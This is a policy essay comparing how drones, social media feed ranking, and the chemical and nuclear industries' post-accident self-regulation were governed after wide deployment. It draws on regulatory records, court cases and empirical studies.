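The FAA does not know who is flying drones without the required registration. By the end of 2025 hobbyists had registered about 1.66 million times since the system began, and about 323,000 held a current registration, down from about 392,000 a year earlier. The FAA thinks many people who bought drones during the pandemic have lost interest. The decline could also come from people who kept flying after their registration lapsed. The FAA's survey goes only to people on the register, so it cannot show how much each explanation accounts for. The commercial register, by contrast, grew by about 24,000 drones in 2025 to 424,516.

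Evidence about how people fly is mixed. A 2020 study used a receiver to detect drones made by DJI, the Chinese company that dominates the market, and Embry-Riddle's *Most Drones in Controlled Airspace Lack FAA Approval* reported that a third also flew too high. More recent FAA-funded research used Remote ID signals from 2025. Unmanned Airspace's *DJI drones account for more than 96% of US operations* reported its finding that 58% of operations exceeded the height limits on the FAA's airport maps, though some of those pilots may have had individual permission to fly higher.

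The same research suggests that most of this activity poses little danger. Only about 5% of operations went above 500 feet, where crewed aircraft routinely fly, and nearly half took place over land with no residents. But the receivers detected only drones that were broadcasting. The people most likely to break the other rules on purpose are also likely to have switched off the signal or never had one, which would leave them out of the data.

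### DJI's barriers, and their removal

For more than a decade, the most effective limits on where drones could fly came from a manufacturer, DJI, rather than a government. DJI says it began building flight barriers into its drones in 2013, when formal rules were sparse. In 2015, the year a DJI drone crashed on the White House lawn, it announced a more elaborate version. Fortune (2015) reports that the drone compared its satellite position with a map of sensitive places, such as airports and prisons, and would not take off there or fly in. Users with verified accounts could unlock some areas, since a surveyor might have a good reason to work beside a runway.

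Little self-governance reaches as far as DJI's did. The company made more than 96% of the drones that researchers detected in 2025, so its software covered almost the whole visible fleet, including drones flown by people who had never read an FAA rule. The software also acted before an offence, whereas Remote ID only helps to find the offender afterwards.

On 13 January 2025 DJI removed the barriers in the United States. Pilots now see a warning and can fly on. DJI (2025) said it made the change because official maps had made its own unnecessary, Remote ID had made enforcement easier, and responsibility should rest with the operator. It had made the same change in Britain and several EU countries a year earlier.

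Four days before DJI removed its flight barriers, one of its drones hit a firefighting plane over the Los Angeles wildfires and put it out of service. The pilot later pleaded guilty. His lawyers said he had relied on the drone's barrier, which had not stopped him. This is some evidence that the barriers were less dependable than people assumed. An FAA-funded study, ASSURE's *Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Traffic Analysis* (2025), still counted their removal as a safety and security concern, and noted that most flights are too short for anyone to intervene.

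DJI is right that it is odd for a private company to decide where people may fly, but its claim about enforcement is weaker. Seven months earlier, GAO had found that the FAA was giving local police little help with Remote ID and that police groups knew little about how to use it. When people in New Jersey reported mysterious drones in late 2024, one local police force told Fox News (*Mystery drones could be identified faster using new detection tool*) that it did not know of any Remote ID database. A regulator could have required the barriers by law at almost no cost while nearly every drone already had them. The FAA never did, so DJI could remove them with a single software update.

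### Shutting out foreign makers

The US government was more concerned that DJI, a Chinese company, might collect data from drones across the country or interfere with them than that its customers would fly into airports. Congress ordered the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to put DJI and its Chinese rival Autel on a list of security risks by 23 December 2025 unless a national security agency cleared them. On 22 December the FCC listed all foreign-made drones, along with foreign parts such as motors, batteries and cameras.

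The FCC has this power because drones contain radios, and no one can sell a new model of radio equipment in the United States without the agency's approval. A listed product cannot get approval. The FCC (2025) said the decision did not stop sales of models it had already authorised or the use of drones people already owned. In January 2026 it also exempted drones that the Pentagon had cleared, and those with enough American content, until the end of the year.

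The ban therefore applies only to future models. That avoided a fight with hundreds of thousands of owners, including police and fire departments, but any spying risk from drones already in use remains until they wear out. The FAA's survey suggests that the average drone lasts about three years. Owners can also replace an old DJI drone with another authorised one while shops have stock.

The supply had already shrunk before the FCC acted. According to the FAA, imports of small drones above the registration weight fell from about 155,000 in 2024 to about 42,000 in 2025. The FAA links the shift away from Chinese suppliers to national security policy. It also notes that most American manufacturers still depend on Chinese parts, so the listing of components, which restricts those parts, could hurt the domestic industry it is meant to help.

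DJI is also fighting its place on a separate Pentagon list of companies that the department believes support China's military. The Pentagon is barred from buying from companies on that list. In August 2026, an appeals court ordered a lower court to reconsider the case because the government had given no public reason for one of its main findings (Godoy and Freifeld, 2026, *Chinese drone maker DJI gets fresh chance to escape Pentagon’s blacklist*). Winning the case would not remove DJI from the FCC's list.

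### Flying out of sight

Delivery companies want to fly drones for miles without anyone watching them, which Part 107 allows only by waiver. In August 2025 the FAA proposed new rules, Part 108, to make such flights routine. Under these rules, the FAA would mainly license the company rather than the individual pilot, as some US states do with robotaxis.

One hard question is which aircraft must give way. A drone pilot who can see an approaching plane can avoid it, but a drone flying beyond its pilot's sight has to detect the plane some other way. Many aircraft broadcast their position through ADS-B Out, though some small and older ones do not. Under the FAA's proposal, a crewed aircraft that doesn't broadcast its position would in some circumstances have to yield to the drone, except in places such as the approaches to airports. In those cases, a private pilot who has flown legally for decades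 without a transmitter would have to buy one or keep clear of small drones that are hard to see.

The FAA reopened public comments on this point in January 2026, and GAO has since found gaps in the agency's plans for avoiding collisions. Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that the final rule was still under White House review on 3 December 2026, four days before Congress's deadline.

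### Europe's different treatment of old drones

The European Union introduced common drone rules at the end of 2020, several years after the United States. They apply equally to hobbyists and businesses and vary with the risk of the flight. Someone flying a drone under 25 kg, within sight and below 120 metres, usually needs only to register and pass an online test, while riskier flights need permission.

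Since January 2024, new drones sold in the EU for low-risk flying have needed a label showing which design standards they meet, and most labelled drones above 250 g must have remote identification. The EU did not require owners of older, unlabelled drones to fit any new equipment. Older drones above 250 g can still fly without a permit, but only far from people and at least 150 metres from places where people live or work. This is easier for owners than a retrofit, and it keeps the least traceable drones away from people they could hurt. It also relies on owners to obey the distance limits, because their drones send out no signal that would reveal a breach.

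### Why licensing could come so late

The FAA already had authority over drones because laws written for aeroplanes covered "aircraft", and the Pirker appeal confirmed that a toy-sized drone counted as one. Once Congress lifted the ban on rules for hobby aircraft, the agency could add drones to a system that already had registers, pilot tests, inspectors and penalties. No agency had comparable authority over encryption inside the United States, so the government had to rely on export licences and persuasion.

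The licence is for flying a drone, which happens in public, not for owning one. In the 2025 data, nearly 93% of operations were within half a nautical mile (about 900 metres) of the operator, so a police officer who sees a drone filming a wedding can generally find the person flying it. Commercial pilots have more reason to comply because they advertise their work, and their clients and insurers can ask for a certificate.

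Enforcement is weaker against operators who want to hide. In December 2018, reported drone sightings closed Gatwick Airport, near London, for more than a day and disrupted the journeys of about 140,000 people. The police never found a culprit. Registration would not have helped, since anyone planning to disrupt an airport would not register, and Remote ID would have helped only if the culprit had left it on.

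The weight threshold leaves another gap. US hobbyists do not have to register drones that weigh less than 0.55 pounds, and DJI designed its Mini series to weigh 249 g, just under the limit. The FAA estimates that Americans had about 885,000 drones below the threshold in 2025. Light drones are exempt because they do less damage when they fall, but they can still carry a camera over a prison wall or fly into the path of a helicopter.

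Controls on manufacturers do not affect home-built drones. A hobbyist can assemble one from a frame, four motors and a flight controller running free software, so no company can install a barrier or a Remote ID signal. Armies do not need the FAA's permission. In Ukraine, both sides build enormous numbers of small attack drones from commercial parts. Some are controlled through a fibre-optic cable many kilometres long, so they emit no radio control signal to detect or jam.

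## Changing a service in daily use: social media recommendation

To make older drones traceable, the FAA had to get each owner to fit a part. A social media company can change its service overnight, even for billions of users, because the software that chooses the posts they see runs on the company's own computers. The hard part is getting companies to make and keep changes that reduce attention and advertising.

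### How a feed ranks posts

Twitter, now X, published much of its ranking code in March 2023. The software worked in four steps, and other large platforms use a broadly similar sequence:

1. **Choosing candidates.** From about 500 million posts a day, the software picked roughly 1,500 for each user, about half of them from accounts the user followed.
2. **Predicting reactions.** A model trained on past behaviour estimated how likely this user was to like each post, reply to it, repost it or report it.
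3. **Scoring.** The software multiplied each probability by a fixed weight and added up the results. A like had a weight of 0.5, a reply 13.5, and a reply that the author then responded to 75. A report counted for minus 369.
4. **Adjusting.** The software removed posts from blocked accounts, avoided long runs by one author and mixed in adverts.

A company decides what it wants from its users when it sets the weights. Suppose a feed has three candidate posts and its model predicts only likes and comments. The table shows how many of each the model predicts for each post from 100 people like the user. A like is worth 1 point throughout.

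| Post | Likes | Comments | Score if a comment is worth 1 | Score if a comment is worth 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's photo of a new baby | 30 | 2 | 32 | 50 |
| A local report on a road closure | 15 | 5 | 20 | 65 |
| A stranger's insult to a politician | 5 | 9 | 14 | 95 |

When a comment is worth 1 point, the baby post ranks first and the insult last. Raising only that weight to 10 reverses the order, even though the posts and the user's tastes haven't changed. Users can't work out the weights from their feeds because they never see the predictions or the posts that ranked too low to appear.

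### Facebook's new goal

In January 2018 Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the News Feed would stop favouring whatever people were most likely to engage with. The new goal was "helping you have more meaningful social interactions" (Fortune, 2018). The software would try to predict which posts would start conversations between friends and rank those higher (Zeman, *Facebook Changes News Feed to 'Bring People Closer Together'*, 2018). People would see less from news outlets and brands, and Zuckerberg expected them to spend less time on Facebook (Mobile Marketing Magazine, *Facebook overhauls news feed to prioritise family and friends*).

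Publishers could see their traffic fall, but nobody outside Facebook knew how it defined a meaningful interaction until Frances Haugen, a former employee, leaked internal documents in 2021. The Wall Street Journal reported that a like had earned a post one point, an emoji reaction or plain reshare five, and a substantial comment 30. Facebook's researchers had warned that this scoring rewarded outrage, because angry posts start long arguments.

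In September 2020 Facebook cut the weight of the angry emoji to zero. According to the documents, which the Washington Post also examined, people then saw less misinformation and less disturbing content, and were just as active as before. Facebook had taken about three years to try this safer setting.

Facebook moved away from the 2018 goal. From 2022 it showed people many more recommended posts from accounts they did not follow, partly to compete with TikTok. In April 2025 Meta, Facebook's parent company, told a court that friends' posts took up 17% of the time people spent on Facebook and 7% on Instagram. Meta wanted a low figure because it was fighting a claim that it monopolised services for keeping up with friends, but even a somewhat higher figure would be hard to reconcile with Zuckerberg's promise.

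### YouTube's borderline videos

In January 2019, YouTube promised to recommend fewer videos that came close to breaking its rules or spread harmful misinformation, such as phony miracle cures, without deleting them (YouTube, 2019). In June, YouTube's *Our ongoing work to tackle hate* reported that US watch time from recommendations of such videos had fallen by more than 50%. By December, the company had made over 30 changes and was reporting an average drop of 70%.

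That figure covers only viewers who did not subscribe to the channels, as Tubefilter noted in *YouTube Says Watch-Time On ‘Borderline’ Content By Non-Subscribers Has Dropped 70%* (2019). Borderline videos made up less than 1% of US watch time to begin with. YouTube decided which videos counted as borderline and did not publish the totals behind the percentage.

Marc Faddoul, Guillaume Chaslot and Hany Farid independently checked YouTube's recommendations in 2020. They collected more than eight million recommendations over 15 months and used their own software to identify conspiracy videos. Recommendations of conspiracy videos had fallen by about 70% by May 2019, but then rebounded and settled at about 40% below the starting level. The researchers did not log in, so they could not see what YouTube recommended to people with a history of watching such videos, who matter most. Their work still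 shows that a company can accurately report an improvement and later lose part of it.

YouTube has since loosened its related rules on removing content. In June 2023 it stopped removing false claims that fraud had decided the 2020 US election, and in September 2025 it offered creators banned under old rules on elections and COVID-19 a chance to return. Outsiders cannot tell how strongly it still limits recommendations of borderline videos.

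### Measures for one election

Facebook prepared emergency measures for the 2020 election, which staff called "break glass" measures. After polling day it gave more weight to publishers that it judged reliable and demoted unreviewed posts that probably broke its rules. Zuckerberg had told the Senate in October that Facebook had stopped recommending political groups. The Markup, a news organisation that paid a panel of Facebook users to share what they saw, found that Facebook kept recommending them through December.

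Facebook had described most of these measures as temporary, and withdrew many of them within weeks. It brought some back after rioters stormed the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Later that month it said it would permanently stop recommending political groups. In January 2025, however, Meta announced it would recommend more political content again and would stop using independent fact-checkers in the United States.

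Outside checks have also become harder. Journalists used Meta's CrowdTangle tool to see which public posts were spreading fastest, until Meta closed it in August 2024. Only approved researchers can use its replacement.

### The Oversight Board

Meta went further than its rivals by giving up some of its power. It created the Oversight Board, a panel of outside lawyers, journalists and academics, and funded it through a trust that began with $130 million. The board started taking cases in October 2020. Meta promised to obey its rulings on whether individual posts stay up and to reply publicly to its broader recommendations, though it does not have to accept them.

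Meta's Oversight Board can correct mistakes about particular posts. Anyone can read its rulings and check whether Meta followed them by restoring a post. But most of what people see depends on ranking scores, which the board has no power to examine. When the board reviewed Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump in 2021, it asked how the design of the News Feed had affected the visibility of his posts, and Facebook declined to answer. Meta also announced its January 2025 changes without consulting the board, which later criticised the company for acting hastily.

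### Replacing the ranked feed

The best evidence on the effects of ranking comes from experiments that Meta and outside academics ran together around the 2020 election. The political scientist Andrew Guess and colleagues described one in *Science* in 2023. From late September to late December 2020, they studied 23,391 Facebook users and 21,373 Instagram users, all consenting adults, and showed a randomly chosen group the newest posts first instead of a ranked feed.

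| | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Daily time with the ranked feed, against the average US user | 73% more | 107% more |
| Daily time with the chronological feed, against the average US user | 37% more | 84% more |
| Change in political content seen after the switch | +15% | +5% |
| Change in content from untrustworthy sources after the switch | +69% | +22% |

The participants were heavier users than average. The chronological feed cut their time on Facebook by about a fifth and on Instagram by about a ninth, though some of the Instagram group's time seems to have moved to TikTok and YouTube. On Facebook, it also nearly halved the uncivil content they saw. Yet surveys found no significant effect on political polarisation, political knowledge or other key attitudes.

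Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues objected in 2024 that Facebook's emergency measures were in effect during the experiment. By their count, the company made 63 such changes to the feed, which cut the share of misinformation that users of the ranked feed saw by at least 24%. So the experiment compared a chronological feed with a ranked one that had less misinformation than usual, which made ranking look better at suppressing misinformation than it normally is. Guess's team had been open about the unusual period, but readers who concluded that Facebook's ordinary ranking reduces misinformation went beyond the evidence.

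The objection matters less for the findings on time spent, but it leaves open how a normal ranked feed affects attitudes. That question also remains open because only the participants changed feeds. If everybody had switched, politicians and publishers might have stopped writing posts to suit the ranking, and an experiment on a few thousand people cannot detect such a change.

Later experiments on X did find political effects. Germain Gauthier and colleagues (2026) reported in *Nature* that moving users from a chronological feed to the ranked one for seven weeks in 2023 shifted some of their opinions in a conservative direction. Moving others off the ranked feed did not shift them back. The ranked feed had led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after leaving it. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to demote posts hostile to democracy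 or to political opponents for ten days. Participants' feelings towards the opposing party warmed by about two points on a 100-point scale. Specific adjustments to ranking may well have more effect than switching it off altogether.

### The Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act places its strictest duties on services used each month by at least 10% of the EU's population, about 45 million people. The companies that run them must look for and reduce serious risks from the design of their services, including risks to elections, children and mental health. They must also pay for independent audits, give researchers access to data and offer at least one feed that does not profile the user (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). The European Commission can order changes and fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, which would be about $12 billion for Meta on its 2025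 revenue. A company can avoid a fine by agreeing to binding commitments. Banning a service requires extreme circumstances and a court order.

The EU's Digital Services Act worked quickly once, against a new feature. In April 2024 TikTok launched a version of its app in France and Spain that gave people points for watching videos and let them exchange the points for gift cards. The Commission opened a case on 22 April, and TikTok suspended the scheme two days later. By August TikTok had made a binding commitment never to bring the scheme back in the EU. Few people had come to depend on the rewards, so TikTok lost little by removing them.

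Cases about established features have taken much longer. The Commission opened its investigation of Instagram and Facebook in May 2024 and did not publish its preliminary finding on their addictive design until July 2026.

| Company | Subject | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| X | Misleading blue checkmarks, advertising archive, researchers' access to data | €120 million fine in December 2025, which X is challenging in court |
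| X | Recommendation system | Under investigation since December 2023; wider inquiry since January 2026 |
| TikTok | Infinite scroll, autoplay and personalised feed | Preliminary finding of a breach, February 2026 |
| TikTok | Protection of children | Preliminary finding, July 2026 |
| TikTok | Repeated harmful recommendations | Preliminary finding, November 2026 |
| Meta | Keeping out children under 13 | Preliminary finding, April 2026 |
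| Meta | Addictive design | Preliminary finding, July 2026 |
| Meta | Scam advertisements | Preliminary finding, December 2026 |
| Meta | Reporting illegal posts and appealing decisions | Binding commitments, December 2026 |

A preliminary finding is an accusation that the company can answer. The Commission had not reached a final decision on any of the feed cases. X's fine, the first under the Act, was for breaching transparency duties, as Pingen explains in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (2026). In July the Commission accepted X's plan to fix these breaches, although a board of national regulators had judged the plan insufficient. X has six months to carry it out, followed by an outside audit, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026). The separate inquiry into X's feed now also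 covers the company's switch to recommendations that use its AI model, Grok.

The November 2026 finding concerns what the European Commission calls rabbit holes. The more someone interacts with one kind of video, the more of it TikTok recommends. The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* lists sadness, isolation and body image as subjects where endless repetition can do harm. TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026).

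TikTok's reports show how little outsiders can learn from a company's assessment of its own risks. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) examines the 2025 report. TikTok's main safeguard is software that breaks up runs of similar videos, but the report omits how much repetition the software allows. To support its claim that the remaining risk is medium, TikTok cites removals of videos that broke its rules. The safeguard deals with videos that broke no rules, so the removals cannot show whether it works. Isola suggests measuring how often, and for how long, people still receive harmful sequences.

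Repeated assessments do not guarantee improvement. At Meta, the risk of scam adverts stayed largely the same through four annual reports, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026). The Commission now wants Meta to check who its advertisers are.

The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026) says that people can easily dismiss Meta's existing time limits, and that parental controls work only for parents with the skill and time to use them. It suggests switching off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, adding effective breaks and making recommendations depend less on engagement. The law firm Slaughter and May replies that such an intervention has few precedents, and that many small European businesses rely on these platforms to find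 customers. Changing the defaults could hurt those businesses, but they would keep their accounts and followers, and users could turn the features back on.

Defaults matter because users do not always keep a setting the law entitles them to. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ruled against Meta for making its non-profiled feed hard to reach and returning users to the profiled one when they reopened the app. The court ordered Meta to keep users' choice of feed. Meta said it would appeal.

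### Age limits and addictive feeds

Australia restricted who may use the services. Since 10 December 2025, platforms including Instagram, TikTok, YouTube, Snapchat and X have had to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from holding accounts. Courts can fine companies up to A$49.5 million for serious breaches, but children and parents face no penalty. In January 2026 the government said platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts.

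Companies acted, but that number is a poor measure of how many children stopped. Australia has only about 2.5 million children aged 8 to 15, so the total must include many people with several accounts and probably some unused accounts. It also leaves out children who gave a false age, borrowed a parent's account or watched videos without logging in. It would be more useful for researchers to follow the same children over time and ask what they use instead. Reddit and a campaign group asked Australia's High Court to overturn the law, arguing partly that it restricts political communication.

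Some US states regulate minors' feeds rather than their accounts. A 2024 New York law bars platforms from using under-18s' personal data to rank posts in their feeds unless a parent agrees. The ban takes effect 180 days after the state's attorney general completes the detailed rules, which were still in draft in September 2025. California passed a similar law the same year. It applies at first only to users whom a company knows to be minors, but from January 2027 companies must take steps to work out users' ages. NetChoice, a technology trade association, sued to stop the California law. In September 2025 a federal appeals court let the feed rule stand for the time being but blocked a rule on hiding like counts.

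These laws would still let a child in New York or California use a chronological feed, so they keep more of the benefits than Australia's law does. They are harder for parents to understand and for regulators to check, because someone has to establish how the software ordered the posts. Every version also depends on knowing a user's age, which may mean asking adults for identity documents or a face scan.

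### Juries and addictive design

US law has long protected platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post. Families who blamed social media for harming their children therefore sued over features the companies had designed themselves, such as infinite scroll, autoplay and notifications.

The first of these cases to reach a jury in Los Angeles concerned a 20-year-old woman who said she had become addicted to social media as a child. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial. In March 2026 the jury found Meta and YouTube negligent, assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and awarded $6 million in all. Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reports that Meta is contesting the conclusion that it designed its platforms to hook young users without concern for their well-being. The trial judge has refused to overturn the verdict, according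 to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*. ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reported YouTube's appeal in July.

In a separate case that March, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million in penalties for misleading the public about children's safety on its platforms.

Meta's share of the Los Angeles award, about $4.2 million, equals roughly 11 minutes of its 2025 revenue, so the pressure comes from the thousands of similar claims still waiting. If the appeal courts uphold the verdict, companies will have reason to change the features before each case comes to trial, without a regulator having to specify a design. If the courts decide that the law protecting platforms also covers these features, most of that pressure will disappear.

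A jury also has to decide what caused one person's illness, and teenagers become depressed for many reasons. The average effects of social media on mental health that researchers have measured are small. In another of the 2020 experiments, people who gave up Facebook for six weeks before the election reported feeling better by 0.06 of a standard deviation. A few people can be seriously harmed even when the average effect is small, and those participants were adults, so the result does not refute the Los Angeles plaintiff's claim. But it is a reason to doubt that redesigning feeds would greatly improve the mental health of a whole population.

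### Free speech and whether the rules would work

US officials have criticised the Digital Services Act as online censorship. In September 2026 the Justice Department asked to support X's challenge to its fine and accused the Commission of trying to regulate companies outside its jurisdiction, as Cook and Chan report in *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (2026). The Commission replied that it had a sovereign right to make laws to protect its citizens. X's fine is a weak example of censorship, because it was for misleading checkmarks and missing data and did not require X to remove any opinion.

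The censorship objection is stronger in the TikTok case. The videos about sadness are lawful and break none of TikTok's rules, and some may help people who feel alone. A regulator that asks TikTok to show fewer of them is influencing which lawful speech people see. Regulating features that work the same way whatever the subject, such as autoplay, or letting users reset their recommendations would be safer. The US Supreme Court left room for similar rules in 2024, when it said that choosing and arranging posts can be protected expression but did not decide whether this includes feeds that respond only to how users behave.

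Objectors also doubt that new rules would achieve much. The 2020 experiment partly supports them, because a chronological feed did not change attitudes and showed people more from untrustworthy sources. But the experiment also showed that ranking keeps people on the app, which is the allegation in the addictive-design cases. A rule on infinite scroll should therefore be tested for whether people, especially teenagers, sleep more or stop when they meant to. Meta and TikTok could run that test in a few weeks. In *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media Design Change?*, Dittmer (2026) argues for clear binding rules instead of further small fixes. Such rules would be easier to defend if companies first had to publish experiments like these.

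### Why a pause was out of reach

In 1974, biologists paused a few gene-splicing experiments that hardly anyone else would miss. By the time researchers had evidence about ranked feeds, billions of people were using the services that included them to talk to relatives, read news and sell goods. When Nepal blocked 26 platforms in September 2025, huge protests followed, driven partly by anger at corruption. The government lifted the block within days, after police had killed protesters.

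Companies could have paused ranking and kept everything else, as the 2020 experiment did for its participants. This would have been technically simple, but a company that did it alone would have expected to lose perhaps a fifth of its heaviest users' time, some of it to rivals that still ranked their feeds. No funder or journal could punish a company that refused to pause, the way the NIH could punish biologists. It was also unclear what evidence would have ended the pause, because researchers were still arguing about what harm the feeds did and to whom.

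A design rule avoids most of these problems. It can change autoplay or a default setting while people keep their accounts, and it binds competitors at the same time, so no company loses users by complying first. The companies are few and want to stay in the EU or US market, so a regulator can find them and fine them. Regulators also have no old copies to recall, unlike with the encryption software that kept accepting weak keys for years after the export rules ended. Liability also remained usable after deployment, because courts compensate people after a harm has happened and do not need to foresee it. Wide use produced the injured users and the internal documents that helped them prove their case.

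The same central control lets a company reverse a change as quickly as it made it. Anyone can see whether infinite scroll is off, but a regulator that limits repetition or engagement has to keep checking for compliance, because a company can change a weight in its recommendation system at any time without users noticing.

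## Making industry promises hold after an accident

Social media companies could quietly loosen their promises because few outsiders could check the feeds. Chemical and nuclear companies also promised to do better long after their products were in wide use, because a disaster at one company in each industry had frightened the public about the whole industry. The nuclear companies set up inspections whose results could reach insurers and a regulator, while the chemical companies mostly reported on themselves for the first fifteen years.

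### Responsible Care

On 3 December 1984 a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, leaked a poisonous gas that killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. In the United States, the share of people with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Industry polls showed that most people did not distinguish between chemical companies, so careful firms shared the blame for careless ones.

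In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council, adopted a programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership. Its six codes listed more than 100 management practices for preventing pollution, running plants safely and dealing with neighbours, suppliers and customers. King and Lenox point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that the codes prescribed practices but not results. The pollution code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying an amount, so a company could meet it by using less office paper.

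Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the assessment. Antitrust law limited how far competitors could punish one another. The association could expel a member but never did, and one board member called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". According to Nash's *Industry Codes of Practice* (2002), only a consultant knew at first how each company was doing. In 1996 the board began giving the names of lagging companies to one of its committees, which urged them to do more. Some companies reportedly resigned from the association instead.

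### Members compared with non-members

Since 1987 US factories have had to report their toxic releases to the Environmental Protection Agency, so King and Lenox could check whether members did better than chemical companies outside the association. They studied 3,606 factories owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by how dangerous it was, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They estimated how much a factory of a given size and type would normally release, and tracked how far above or below that level each factory was.

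Members of Responsible Care started out dirtier than similar firms and improved no faster after 1990. In the main comparison they improved more slowly, though the difference was not statistically significant once the researchers allowed for fixed differences between firms. Meanwhile, the whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted releases by nearly half. The association could have credited Responsible Care with a steep fall in its members' pollution, even though firms outside the program were improving at least as fast.

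Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, criticise that second test because it relied on the few firms that joined or left during the period. It also used unreliable output figures, since a plant whose output had fallen by 20% might report the change as 0.8, 8 or 80. Their own study, covering 1988 to 2001, allowed for the possibility that firms with worse pollution problems were more likely to join, and still found no benefit. By their final estimate, members' plants released about 16% more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants.

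Responsible Care seems to have done better on accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimated that membership prevented about three accidents per 100 plants each year, a 69% reduction. A different method put the reduction at 0.66 accidents, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

### Adding outside certification

The association told the Duke Chronicle, a student newspaper reporting on the pollution research, that it had replaced the codes with a new management system and added a security programme with outside checks (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). From 2005 the association required every member to get outside certification.

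Two studies tested whether certification had helped by comparing members with non-members from 1996 to 2010. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, found no discernible average effect on emissions at 821 plants. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants.

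One likely reason is that auditors can certify a company's procedures without measuring its results. Under an earlier, optional scheme that Nash describes, reviewers checked that a company had a written plan for transport accidents, but not whether the plan worked. The company owned the report and decided who could see it. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) says that nearly 1,200 member facilities now undergo outside audits and that members have cut hazardous air pollutants by 6% since 2017. It gives no figures for non-members, so readers can't tell whether members did better than other companies, the same problem that King and Lenox had to solve.

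Chemical distributors enforced a similar code much more strictly. Their association ended three memberships in 1995 and nine more when companies refused an on-site audit. Manufacturers had been auditing distributors separately, so a single outside audit spared distributors repeated visits. A distributor that refused it risked losing suppliers. Nash thought such codes might work best when large companies impose them on their trading partners, but knew of no study showing that the distributors' code had reduced pollution.

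### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) the same year to inspect one another's plants. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) quotes its founding chairman: "Each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee". The nuclear commentator Jack Devanney adds that the owners of US reactors are also tied together financially, because they in effect insure one another under the Price-Anderson Act, which governs compensation for nuclear accidents.

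INPO collects operating data from every plant and periodically sends inspection teams that include experienced operators. It rates each plant and shares the ratings with the industry's chief executives, but does not publish them. In 2026 Ho Nieh, chair of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), called this process "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does" (Camacho, 2026, *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*). Insurers use INPO's practices to decide whether to cover a reactor and how much to charge. Devanney thinks a plant outside INPO could hardly get insurance.

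The NRC can close a plant. According to King and Lenox, INPO has twice shown the NRC its own assessment of a member, and in one of those cases the NRC ordered a shutdown. Following Joseph Rees, who wrote the main study of INPO, they call the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". Industry leaders explain INPO's success differently. Claims Journal (2010) credited chief executives' involvement and harsh but private reviews, rather than federal authority or penalties. The two explanations are hard to separate, because an executive who acts on a private warning may be thinking of the regulator.

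The US nuclear industry's record improved after Three Mile Island. A year after the accident, reactors ran about 60% of the time, and by 2010 they had produced more than 90% of their maximum output for three years. The presidential commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill found that nuclear plants had far fewer automatic emergency shutdowns and had cut radiation accident rates to a sixth of their 1980s level. It credited INPO "in part" for these improvements, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety*.

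Nobody can say how large that part was. Every US company with a nuclear plant belongs to INPO, so there are no non-members to compare them with. The NRC, the insurers and the industry's research institute were also working on the same problems, and operators were gaining experience. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026), even an INPO executive gives the plants' own staff most of the credit. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology modelled INPO's effect in 1998 and concluded that it had led to fewer unplanned shutdowns, but their model is weaker evidence than a comparison with non-members would be.

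The absence of another meltdown is weak evidence too, because meltdowns are rare. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten almost through the steel lid of the reactor vessel, even though both INPO and the NRC had been inspecting the plant.

### When it pays to keep a promise

A company that cares only about money will keep a safety promise if

**C < p × F + q × L**

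- **C** is the yearly cost of keeping the promise.
- **p** is the chance that someone detects a lapse.
- **F** is the penalty for a detected lapse.
- **q** is the increase in the yearly chance of an accident if the company lapses.
- **L** is the company's own loss from that accident.

The figures below are invented to show how the inequality works and do not estimate either industry's real costs.

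| | Chemical company | Nuclear company |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of keeping the promise (C) | $2 million | $20 million |
| Chance of detection (p) | 5% | 80% |
| Penalty (F) | $1 million | $25 million |
| Expected penalty (p × F) | $0.05 million | $20 million |
| Added chance of an accident (q) | 2 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Company's own loss (L) | $300 million | $5 billion |
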